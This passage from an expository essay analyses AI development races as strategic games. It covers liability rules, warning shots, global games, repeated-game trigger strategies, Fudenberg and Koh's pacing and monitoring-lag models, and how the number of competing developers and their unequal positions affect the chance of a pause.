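| Only the developer at fault | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Harmony |

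Racing alone is worth the same in both rows, but the payoff from holding back while a rival races is different. If accidents are private, a developer that holds back can benefit from its rival's recklessness, because there is a 40% chance that the rival drops out. If accidents are shared, the developer gains nothing by holding back.

Most real accidents probably fall in between, and liability law can move them toward the second row. Let f be a fine on a developer whose system causes a disaster, measured so that 1 is the difference between safe success and disaster. The game is then a stag hunt when d is above e/(2(1 + f)), and harmony when d is above e/(e + f). With e at 0.5 and no fine, the game becomes a stag hunt when d is above 25%, and it is never harmony. A fine of 1 lowers the stag hunt threshold to 12.5% and the harmony threshold to 33%. So a fine can make stopping worthwhile even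 when a rival won't stop, which a worse shared disaster can't do.

Tan derives a "double liability rule", under which the fine should be twice D. The fine has to account for both the rival's loss in a disaster, which a player deciding alone ignores, and the player's own loss, which has cancelled out. In the example above, a fine of 400 would delay deployment until AGI was worth 112.5, the value at which the two players together stop losing from deployment.

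He says this closes the suicide region, but that is true only if the player's expected payoff excludes the fine. At 112.5, a player that deploys first expects to lose 40, including the fine, and it deploys anyway because it would also lose 40 by going second. Sharing the prize does close the region. If the second player gets 44% of the value in this example, neither player has a reason to deploy while it expects to lose by doing so.

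Nobody could pay a fine of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and no court would be left to collect it. Tan therefore wants developers to post a bond or put money in escrow in advance, and to forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The fine in his formula applies only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, but an uncertified developer would lose the bond either way, so the bond can be much smaller and have the same effect. In the example, a bond of 80 would delay an uncertified deployment as long as a fine of 400 would. Even the smaller sum would be enormous for a disaster that ended civilisation, and Tan presents the rule mainly as a target for accidents that people would survive.

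He argues that such penalties would also discourage the worst accidents, since large and small accidents have the same cause and a developer can't tell in advance which it is risking. That doesn't seem to follow, because a company might get very good at preventing the failures that certifiers test for while learning little about the kind that can happen only once.

### When a warning arrives

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but physicists went on worrying until the first test in 1945 (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, 2022). The United States carried on developing the bomb, partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building one too.

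Tan expects warnings about AI to do no better. Some people hope for a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shocks developers into cooperating. He predicts it would fail unless it led to new liability rules or prize sharing. Otherwise it would only raise D, which cancels out.

A warning can change the accident risk as well as the size of the disaster, though, and the risk doesn't cancel out completely even in Tan's model. If d rises from 20% to 50%, the value at which a player deploys rises from 12.5 to 20, because the prize is less likely to materialise. This discourages deployment only weakly. A higher risk has a stronger effect on the comparison between T and R, which his model leaves out.

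He also thinks a warning shot could speed up the race if each side believes its own system is safer. Letting the rival go first then adds an expected loss of D multiplied by the difference between the two risks. If a player puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 30%, and D is 200, this "saviour premium" is 20. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep its rival from deploying one.

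But a more dangerous rival is also a reason to want a mutual pause. For two developers that don't mind who wins, the trust threshold was (b − a)/(b + a), where a is a developer's own risk and b is its rival's. A warning that doubles both risks leaves the threshold unchanged, but one that raises only b increases it. With a at 10%, raising b from 30% to 50% raises the threshold from 50% to 67%. An accident that each side can blame on the other's carelessness is therefore worse for cooperation than one caused by a flaw in a method they both use.

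If two developers face the same risk and have an enmity of 0.5, the stag hunt begins at a risk of 25% (e/2), and restraint becomes risk dominant only above 40% (2e/(2 + e)). A warning that raises both developers' risk estimates from 10% to 30% therefore moves them from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt in which restraint is not yet risk dominant. At that level of risk, each should pause if it is at least 78% sure that the other will.

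A developer that still believes the risk is 10% will race whatever the other does. So A can be 78% sure that B will pause only if it is at least 78% sure that B has taken the warning as seriously as A has. Even that isn't enough. Suppose both take the warning equally seriously and A knows this, but B is only 70% sure that A does. B will race. If A realises that B has this doubt, A will race too, although both believe the danger is real and would rather pause together.

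This is a problem for Roussel and colleagues' argument that a moratorium on superintelligence is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Their evidence includes the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Growing concern raises each government's estimate of the danger, but each government also has to know that the other's estimate has risen, and that the other knows the same about it.

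### Slightly different readings

Two developers that study the same warning will rarely make exactly the same estimate from it. In a stag hunt, even a tiny difference can decide the outcome. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studied two-player, two-action games in which each player sees the payoffs with a small error. As the errors shrink toward zero, the players' reasoning about each other forces them to choose the risk-dominant action.

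*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) analyzes the stag hunt. A share of the stag is worth 1, hunting it alone is worth 0, and a hare is worth x. Each hunter looks around the forest and forms his own estimate of x. If his estimate is above 1, he hunts hares whatever his partner does.

A hunter who estimates a hare's value at just below 1 would prefer the stag if his partner came along. But there is about an even chance that his partner's estimate is above 1, so he goes after hares as well. That makes hares the better choice for someone with a slightly lower estimate, and so on down to one half, where an even chance of help is just enough to make the stag worthwhile. Another chain runs upward from hunters who think a hare is worth less than nothing. The two chains meet at one half, which leaves only one outcome. Hunters go for hares if their estimate is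 above one half and for the stag if it is below, whatever the size of the errors.

A similar chain can undo a pause. With e at 0.5, a developer that puts the accident risk below 25% will race. One that puts it at 26% would pause only if it were about 95% sure that its rival would too. The rival's estimate could easily be under 25%, so the developer races. A developer at 27% must then allow for rivals at 26% racing, and the chain continues up to 40%. A warning that raised both developers' estimates to about 30% would turn their prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but they would still race.

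Above 40%, the result is less reassuring than it seems. *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty* (Levin, 2006) states that it requires each action to be dominant somewhere in the range of possibilities. In the illustrative model with a single accident risk, racing is dominant when the risk is low, but pausing is never dominant. No chain of reasoning can therefore start from the high-risk end, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium even at a risk of 90%.

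Liability can create the missing range of risk, in which pausing is dominant. With a fine of 1, that range starts at 33%, and the two chains of reasoning meet at about 18%. Developers with slightly different readings of the risk would then pause whenever it is above about 18%, even though pausing is dominant for none of them between 18% and 33%. It is enough that each knows the other might be in the range where pausing is dominant.

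People don't follow such long chains of reasoning, and van Damme and Carlsson admit as much about Rousseau's hunters, who scarcely thought about the next day. In the experiments that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled, risk dominance predicted players' choices only moderately well. But the risk-dominant choice can attract people without much reasoning. Van Damme and Carlsson describe a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if the stranger declines. They suspect that many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first. A developer with an enmity of 0.5 faces the same odds when the accident risk is 27%.

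The result also depends on the kind of doubt. In another version of the hunt, each hunter has a small, independent chance of finding an unusually tempting hare. No chain forms, and cooperation can survive. If each developer had a 10% chance of some hidden reason to race, such as a cash shortage, its rival could still be 90% sure that it wouldn't race, which is more than the 78% needed for cooperation when the accident risk is 30%. Van Damme and Carlsson think the right version depends on the context. Uncertainty about how a rival reads shared evidence resembles the first version, and uncertainty about its finances or its leaders' grudges resembles the second.

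Publishing a warning can help because each side then knows what the other has seen. Morris and Shin (2000) use this idea in *Global Games* to explain why financial markets react so strongly when central bankers state the obvious. Traders learn little about the economy from these statements, but they find out what other traders now know. For the same reason, a joint public finding on a dangerous capability should do more to support a pause than two private briefings of equal quality.

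The extra influence is a drawback if the public finding is wrong. Levin describes a model by Morris and Shin in which people want their choices to be close both to the truth and to one another's, and so rely too much on public information. Making that information more precise can leave them worse off, but only if it is less than one eighth as precise as each person's private information.

### When safer technology invites more racing

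Reassurance can make rivals less careful, just as a warning can make them more careful. Stafford and colleagues study this in a model where states have a reason to wait, because they learn over time how to make a technology safer.

Two states start at different levels of knowledge on a scale from 1 to 3, and each has a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, or deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build. At level 2 it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, at a greater risk of a disaster for both sides. At level 3 the technology is safe and always works. The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, which is the illustrative model's scale shifted down by 1.

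In one of their examples, e is 0.3, one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, and the weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. Their equations then give these results:

| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Both deploy it at once | 17% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If they draw level, both deploy the powerful one | 9% |
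| 21% | Both wait. If they draw level, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |

A safety advance that cut the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16% would make a disaster about four times as likely, because the two states would no longer leave that version alone until they had mastered it. Even an advance that cut the risk almost to 5% would leave the overall chance of disaster slightly higher than it was at 21%. If a credible warning convinced both states that the risk was 21% when they had thought it was 16%, they would wait, and a disaster would be less likely.

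This doesn't mean that safety research is usually harmful. If enmity is high, states may already be deploying their most dangerous technology, and making it safer then reduces the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on a less powerful version that states might use instead. They also find that lower enmity never increases the overall risk, which they can't say of most other changes.

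A state that is somewhat behind its rival can be more dangerous than one that is level. If it hates to lose and its inferior technology has a decent chance of working, it gambles on that technology. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance at less risk, so it becomes more careful. This is still true when an accident harms only the state that caused it, although neither state then has a reason to deploy early just to prevent the other's accident.

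All these results describe the safest equilibrium, but the model often has more than one. The safest and most dangerous equilibria differ most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate. In that range, states hold back only if they expect each other to, so they may keep racing even after a warning strong enough to make caution possible.

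## Races in which each side can watch and respond

In most of the models so far, each developer chooses once. Real developers can see at least part of what their rivals are doing and respond to it. A pause can then hold even in a prisoner's dilemma, because if one developer breaks it, its rival will start racing too.

### The threat of racing later

Suppose two developers play the same prisoner's dilemma round after round, and each follows a *trigger strategy*. It pauses as long as its rival does, but if the rival ever races, it races in every later round. Let δ be the weight a developer puts on the next round relative to the current one. Breaking the pause gains it T − R once, then costs it R − P in every later round. Those losses are worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today, so it keeps to the pause if

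δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With an accident risk of 10% and an enmity of 0.5, the illustrative model gave T = 0.9, R = 0.75 and P = 0.675. Restraint is then self-enforcing if δ is at least 0.15/0.225, or 0.67. (Using these payoffs in every round treats an accident as the loss of one round's payoff, which is optimistic.)

A round lasts as long as a rival needs to notice a breach and respond. A developer that values next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's gives payoffs almost four years away a weight of 0.67, so it would keep to the pause even if its rival took three years to respond to a breach. If it also sees a 30% chance each year that something else will end the contest, its rival has to be able to respond within about ten months for it to keep to the pause.

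Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two developers that always race are also in equilibrium. With δ at 0.8, the average payoffs per round are:

| | B uses the trigger strategy | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the trigger strategy** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.63, 0.72 |
| **A always races** | 0.72, 0.63 | 0.675, 0.675 |

Each round is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the choice between the two strategies is a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 60%.

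All of this requires later rounds. If a developer that races alone wins for good, its rival never gets to retaliate, and the original prisoner's dilemma returns. Even a modest chance of a decisive victory makes cooperation much harder to sustain. Suppose a developer that races while its rival stops has a probability q of winning permanently, and that winning is worth 0.9 in every later round. The rival can retaliate only if the attempt fails, so the condition becomes δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.67. With q at 20%, δ has to be at least 0.83. Once q reaches one third, the threat of retaliation can't sustain cooperation, however patient the developers are.

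A known finishing date also undermines the threat of retaliation. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both developers race in it. Since they will race in the last round anyway, neither loses anything by racing in the round before, and so on back to the start. People rarely reason that far ahead, but the players in Silipo's experiment did stop cooperating as they neared the finish.

### Keeping pace with safety

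Fudenberg and Koh published two models in 2026 in which firms act continuously instead of in rounds. In the later one, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a full pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Each firm's capability grows at its chosen speed. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or in society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1.

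There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the more capable firm is above it, both face a *hazard*, a chance of disaster per unit of time, which may grow with the distance. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB),

where α is larger than β. A firm's own progress therefore raises its profits, its rival's progress lowers them, and equal progress by both raises them. Firms discount future profits at a rate r.

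Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g. Fudenberg and Koh first look for equilibria in which each firm responds only to the current positions of the two firms and the threshold. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, they find three regions:

| Hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cut-offs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
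| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

If the hazard varies with distance, the relevant figure is the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the varying hazard.

The lower cut-off comes from comparing what happens when both firms race with what happens when both pace. Racing makes each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than that, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together.

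The upper cut-off concerns a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. The leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α if it slows to g, and its rival's progress harms it equally whether or not it slows. Slowing down therefore benefits the leader only if the hazard it avoids is greater than the growth it gives up.

At an effective hazard of 0.9, joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 0.40, to each firm, taking its current rate of profit as 1. Joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + 0.9), or 0.345. Both firms therefore prefer joint pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm starts at the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that always races. The firm gets 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and then races again, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

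The firm loses little here if it slows down and the rival never joins in. If the rival did join in pacing once it had caught up, the firm would get 0.370. The firm should therefore slow down, rather than race throughout, if it thinks the chance of the rival joining in is above about 17%.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader has to slow down and let the firm that is behind race until it catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader that earns more than about 2.4 times its rival's profits would rather keep racing.

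Firms may also not pace if they start too far above the threshold. In this model, pausing doesn't remove the danger until safety has caught up. With the same constant hazard, two level firms will wait only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 units of time, and otherwise they race forever. A late warning may therefore have no effect, even on firms that would have paced if warned earlier.

### Deadlock, stag hunt and something like harmony

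The lowest region resembles deadlock. At a hazard of 0.4, joint racing is worth 0.417 to each firm and joint pacing 0.40, so neither wants an agreement. If they race forever, disaster is certain eventually, but it takes 2.5 units of time on average, and at a discount rate of 3, profits that far off are worth almost nothing.

These firms count a disaster only as lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the harm to society. A race could therefore be a deadlock for two companies even though everyone else has good reason to stop it. Developers' lack of interest in a pause is weak evidence of whether one would be worthwhile.

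The middle region is a stag hunt. A firm gains nothing by breaking a pact, because its rival immediately sees the breach and responds. The firm then gets a mutual race worth 0.345 instead of a head start.

Firms in this model can also use trigger strategies, in which they pace until one of them breaks the pact and then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cut-off, this threat can keep both firms pacing permanently if and only if both prefer pacing to a mutual race. The result holds for a wide range of profit functions.

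But a self-enforcing pact can still be unsafe. If the gains from a firm's own progress are large enough, both firms can do better by taking turns racing past the threshold than by pacing, and that arrangement can also be self-enforcing.

In the highest region, the game looks like harmony to a leader, which would slow down even if its rival never did. It looks different to a firm exactly level with its rival, because the rival would push the frontier forward just as fast even if that firm slowed down. The label "pacing only" is also slightly too strong, because the theorem rules out always racing as an equilibrium of this kind but doesn't rule out others in which firms sometimes race.

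### When a breach stays hidden

So far, each firm could always see the other's capability. In reality, developers keep their newest systems internal for a time before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed monitoring lag, during which rivals can't see a new capability and it produces neither profit nor danger.

Suppose both firms have been pacing, and one secretly starts to race. It builds a lead during the lag before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but it can't go any faster than the first firm, so the lead is permanent. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula gives a breach a value of 0.345 with no lag, 0.382 with a lag of 0.3 and 0.410 with a lag of 1. Pacing is worth 0.40 whatever the lag, so the pact holds only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61.

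Beyond that point, each firm would race if the other paced, even though both still prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. If breaches were never detected, the payoffs would be T = 0.417, R = 0.40, P = 0.345 and S = 0.256.

How long a lag the pact can survive depends heavily on the danger:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
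|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |

When the hazard is below 0.5, the firms prefer to race however short the lag is. Above 1.0, pacing can hold at any lag, because even a secret race would add more danger than profit. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so better monitoring can make a pact possible but doesn't guarantee one.

The model's unit of time has no fixed length, so these figures don't translate into months. But doubling the discount rate, the hazard and the effects of progress on profits would halve every lag in the table. An agreement that can tolerate six months of secrecy in a slow-moving industry might tolerate only three in one that moves twice as fast.

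The permitted lag can also shrink during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models mutual restraint between two countries whose computing power keeps growing while they comply. As it grows, each country has less time to respond to a secret advance by the other, even if the gap in capabilities stays the same, and deterrence requires more monitoring. The paper suggests tightening detection standards over time or scheduling an earlier restart.

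Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as METR that tracks a company's research from the inside. An evaluator at only one company wouldn't be enough, because that company's rival could still break the pact unseen.

Openness looks better here than in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because a developer that learns of a rival's breach can respond to it, and the prospect of a response deters breaches.

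The assumption that a hidden system is harmless until deployment is doubtful. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A system that did research inside a company could speed up that company's progress before any rival knew the system existed, and it could also cause an accident there.

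The model also leaves out decisive victory. A side that races secretly gains a lasting advantage in profits, but its rival stays in business and can still make the race more costly for it. If a hidden lead could settle the contest for good, even immediate retaliation after deployment would come too late, and the critical lag would be shorter than the time needed to win.

### What makes pacing easier

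In the model, faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. Faster safety progress helps because pacing firms give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the two cut-offs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. At a constant hazard of 0.45, racing is the only equilibrium when g is 0.5, but always racing is no longer an equilibrium when g is 0.8.

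Safety research can therefore make either pacing or racing more attractive, and a single project might do both. It favors pacing when it raises the threshold faster, and racing when it only makes exceeding the threshold less dangerous, much as safer technology did in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

Faster safety progress may not end a race. If the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can survive even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can. Racing adds little danger in that case because the distance grows so slowly.

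Patience matters when the hazard grows during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later on. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, neither cut-off depends on r.

The two firms have the same profit function and know exactly where the threshold is. They can't pay to raise it, so the model leaves out one of the main things a developer could do during a pause. Real developers also disagree about how safe their systems are, and a firm that believes it is below the threshold may look to its rival like one that has broken the pact. Fudenberg and Koh chose the parameter values to illustrate the results, so the example can't show which region AI developers are in.

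### Who stops first?

Whereas the result about monitoring lags starts with two firms that are already pacing, *Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two models by Fudenberg and Koh, starts with two that are racing. Each advances at full speed until it stops, and can't restart. In a revised version, Fudenberg and Koh justify this assumption by arguing that rebuilding teams and infrastructure could be too costly. Only pushing the frontier forward creates danger, so the danger disappears when both firms have stopped, and each keeps earning profits from what it has built.

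If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race can go no further than the point at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology stayed at its current level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. The race will go at least as far as the point at which a monopolist would stop.

The gap between the floor and the ceiling can be large. In one example, firms compete for shares of a growing prize and the hazard rises with the technology. The floor is then a technology level of about 1.9, and the ceiling is about 3.5, where the hazard is nearly twice as high. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this case, both firms go to the ceiling. Watching each other keeps the race finite, but the firms are still less cautious than a single firm would be.

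If firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, racing forever can also be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. In the main example, this happens when a rival takes more than 15 units of time on average to notice. The threshold is this high, even though disaster arrives after only one unit on average if the race continues, because a mutual stop is worth 10 and a race to the end only 1.2. A firm will therefore stop first even if there is only a one in 16 chance that its rival notices before disaster.

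If each firm learns sooner what the other is doing, both eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still rather stop second, because the first to stop loses ground until the other notices. The race may therefore pass the ceiling while each waits for the other, but the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in noticing.

Doubts about the rival make matters worse. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. With an average lag of two units, there are three possibilities:

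- If each firm is less than about 9% sure that its rival is rational, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms might stop together at once or might race forever.
- Above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile against a rival that is likely enough to keep racing until it hears the news. Two rational firms might still race forever, but the maximum probability of this falls quickly as trust rises.

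These thresholds are low because a mutual stop is worth much more than a race, which is also why the firms tolerate long lags.

Faster monitoring can prevent a stop in this version. If two firms plan to stop on the same day, each may be tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped, and faster monitoring makes waiting more attractive by shortening the wait. If both wait, neither stops. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. They can stop together if the average lag before a firm learns that its rival has stopped is longer than about 2.3 units of time, and stopping first is worthwhile if the lag is shorter than about 0.6. At lags in between, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.

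Somewhat better monitoring could help preserve an existing pause but make it harder to start one. A partial remedy might be to make the stop verifiable at a set time, so that neither developer can wait for the other's proof before committing.

The model changes again if the danger remains after everyone has stopped, for instance because the systems already built could still cause a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm then compares the growth in its profits with

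(increase in hazard from further progress) / (r + current hazard).

The firm stops when its profit growth is no higher than this ratio. Suppose r is 0.1, profits grow by 0.3 per unit of progress and the hazard rises by 0.1. If the current hazard is 0.1, the ratio is 0.5 and the firm stops, but if the current hazard is 0.4, the ratio is 0.2 and the firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. A warning that existing systems are more dangerous than previously thought could therefore prolong the race, unless stopping also offers a way to make those systems safer.

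## More than two developers, and unequal ones

Most of the calculations so far involve two developers of equal strength. The United States alone has at least five companies building frontier systems (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and China has others. Some of these companies are well ahead of the rest. A developer deciding whether to pause therefore has to predict what several rivals will do, and they may not all have the same reasons to stop.

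### When one racer can spoil a pause

Suppose n developers are in a stag hunt where pausing is worthwhile only if everybody pauses. Each developer then needs the chance that all its rivals pause to be at least p*, the trust threshold. If each rival pauses with probability p, and they decide independently, that chance is p to the power n − 1. So the confidence a developer needs in each rival is

p = (p*)^(1/(n − 1)).

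If p* is 0.5, a developer with one rival has to be 50% sure that the rival will cooperate, but a developer with four rivals has to be 84% sure that each will.

How confident a developer needs to be depends heavily on whether its rivals decide independently. If a single event, such as a new law or an unusually convincing test result, would make all four rivals stop, the developer needs to be only 50% sure that the event will happen.

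Sometimes a pause can survive a few holdouts, for instance if they don't have enough chips to reach a dangerous capability soon. A developer then needs much less confidence in each rival:

| Rivals that must pause | p* = 0.50 | p* = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| The only rival | 50% | 78% |
| All four | 84% | 94% |
| Any three of four | 61% | 78% |
| Any two of four | 39% | 57% |

But a developer may prefer to race if it expects enough others to pause without it. As in the game of chicken, each developer would like to be one of the holdouts, so an agreement that can tolerate two holdouts must specify which two developers can hold out.

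The table also keeps p* fixed, and in the illustrative model extra rivals change the payoffs too. If n developers all pause, each has a 1/n chance of finishing first, so R is 1 − e(n − 1)/n. A lone racer still gets 1 − d. The game is therefore a stag hunt only if

d > e(n − 1)/n.

With e at 0.5, the accident risk has to be above 25% for two developers to be in a stag hunt, 33% for three and 40% for five. The threshold rises because a developer that races alone raises its chance of winning from 1/n to certainty, which is a bigger gain when there are more developers. If a warning puts the risk at 30%, two developers are in a stag hunt, but three are in a prisoner's dilemma.

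If the game is still a stag hunt with more developers, each one must be more confident that the others will pause before it should pause too. At a 50% accident risk, a developer with one rival should pause if it thinks the rival is more than a third likely to do so. With four rivals, it has to think each is about 86% likely to pause.

### Do more competitors mean more danger?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of doom but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

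A firm's expected payoff from reaching AGI is positive below a critical market size and negative above it. Firms still race when the payoff is negative, because doom would hit them whether or not they took part.

Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 1 to the firm that gets it safely and nothing to the others, and doom costs every firm 4. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed. If it wins, the chance of doom is the square root of the fraction of its resources that it spent on speed. Balancing a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly higher risk gives an equilibrium chance of doom of (n − 1)/(3.5n − 1):

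| Firms | Chance of doom | Payoff from reaching AGI first | Payoff if a rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 0.17 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 21% | −0.05 | −0.84 |
| 5 | 24% | −0.21 | −0.97 |

The critical size in this example is between two and three firms. With three firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to build it, each would much rather be first. If its rivals had all stopped, a firm would have no reason to run a 21% risk, though it might continue more slowly.

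In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AI safer, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as on speed (UChicago Harris, 2026). A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety first could also help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

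The same account predicts that if one company convincingly commits to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a less encouraging result for N evenly matched labs. If one slows down a little, the others follow only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would keep whoever won. This condition always holds with two labs. With four, the prize has to be more than eight times that amount, and with five, more than 15 times.

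In Gan's baseline of three labs, a big cut by one lab slows the others, but not by much. If one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That fall is about 27% of the reduction that a common limit would achieve.

Gan also finds that the risk from competition rises with the number of labs, from 53% for two labs to 75% for three and 81% for four or five. He assumes here that the number of labs doesn't affect the total danger at a given speed. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down as the field grows, but the overall risk still rises in his calculations, which go up to five labs.

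Polborn (2025), who co-wrote the model of speed and safety a year later, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In the 2025 model, developers choose how tightly to restrain a technology. Looser restraints make it stronger, but beyond some unknown point the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone, so the danger depends only on the least restrained developer. With more rivals, a small gain in strength is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the developer that causes it. Two competitors are therefore the worst case, as long as a catastrophe would hurt a developer more than winning would benefit it.

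Suppose winning is worth a tenth as much as a catastrophe is bad, and a technology 10% stronger than a rival's is about 17 times as likely to win. Polborn's formula then gives a 42% risk of catastrophe with two developers and 32% with five. But the formula ensures only that no developer can gain by changing its restraints slightly. With five developers, one could still gain by loosening its restraints a lot. The lowest risk at which nobody would do so is about 38%, so having more competitors still lowers the risk, but only slightly.

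The two conclusions differ because the danger has a different source in each model. In the simple contest for a prize, adding firms lowered each firm's spending but raised the total. The lower individual spending matters more if the danger depends on the single most reckless developer, while the higher total matters more if it depends on the speed of the whole industry or on how many developers could have an accident. The second case seems closer to AI, since each company trains and tests its own systems.

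Polborn's model is more useful for thinking about developers that differ in how much they want to win. In equilibrium they all loosen their restraints equally, because a developer that is more careful than its rivals falls behind without making anyone safer. How much restraint is possible depends only on the developer that most wants to win.

Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, much as mutual racing is in a stag hunt. Polborn points out that developers could avoid that outcome by moving one after another. In a stag hunt with five developers, the last would pause if it saw that the other four had. The fourth would foresee this and pause if the first three had, and so on back to the first. For this to work, each pause would have to be visible and hard to reverse.

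### Leaders and laggards

A developer that is ahead has less to gain by racing. In the illustrative model, let e be 0.5 and d be 25%, and suppose the leader has an 80% chance of finishing first if both developers pause or both race. If the leader raced while the laggard paused, the leader's chance would rise by 20 percentage points. That gain is worth 0.1, much less than the 0.25 it would lose from the accident risk. If the leader paused and the laggard was certain to overtake it by racing, the laggard's chance would rise by 80 points, which is worth 0.4.

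It may not be certain. Suppose that if it fails to overtake, the leader resumes after the pause and finishes safely. The outcome then depends on the laggard's chance of overtaking:

| Chance of overtaking a paused leader | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Pauses | Pauses |
| 50% | Pauses | Races |
| 100% | Races | Races |

At 25%, the leader should pause even if the laggard races (a payoff of 0.84 rather than 0.68). The laggard then gets 0.60 by pausing and 0.56 by racing, so it pauses too. At 50%, the laggard gets 0.63 by racing, so it races, and the leader still does slightly better by pausing.

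At 100%, the leader has the payoffs of a stag hunt and the laggard has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but the laggard would break the pause and the leader knows it. Reassuring the laggard about the leader's intentions wouldn't help. The laggard would need some other reason to stop, such as a share of the prize or a penalty for racing.

Under the formulas that Roussel and colleagues use, a laggard with a 20% chance of winning could raise it to 53% by racing while the leader paused. This assumes settings under which a lone racer beats an equal rival 82% of the time. In the example above, the leader would also start racing once the laggard's chance of overtaking passed 52%, so even a strong favorite may not be far enough ahead to pause alone safely.

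Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft bachelor's thesis, calculates how large a safe margin has to be in a different model. Two teams choose how intensively to use AI, which makes everyone richer but raises the risk of catastrophe. The team with the higher total of head start and AI use wins, and the loser's consumption is lower than the winner's by a fraction b. The leader can choose the level of AI use that is best for society and still win if its head start is at least

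−(1/σ) × ln(1 + (σ/g) × ln(1 − b)),

where g is the growth that each unit of AI use adds and σ is the risk. If each unit adds 10% to growth and 1% to risk, and the loser consumes 30% less, the leader needs a head start of 3.6 units. The laggard could win only by using at least 3.6 units more AI than the leader, and the added danger would outweigh the gain.

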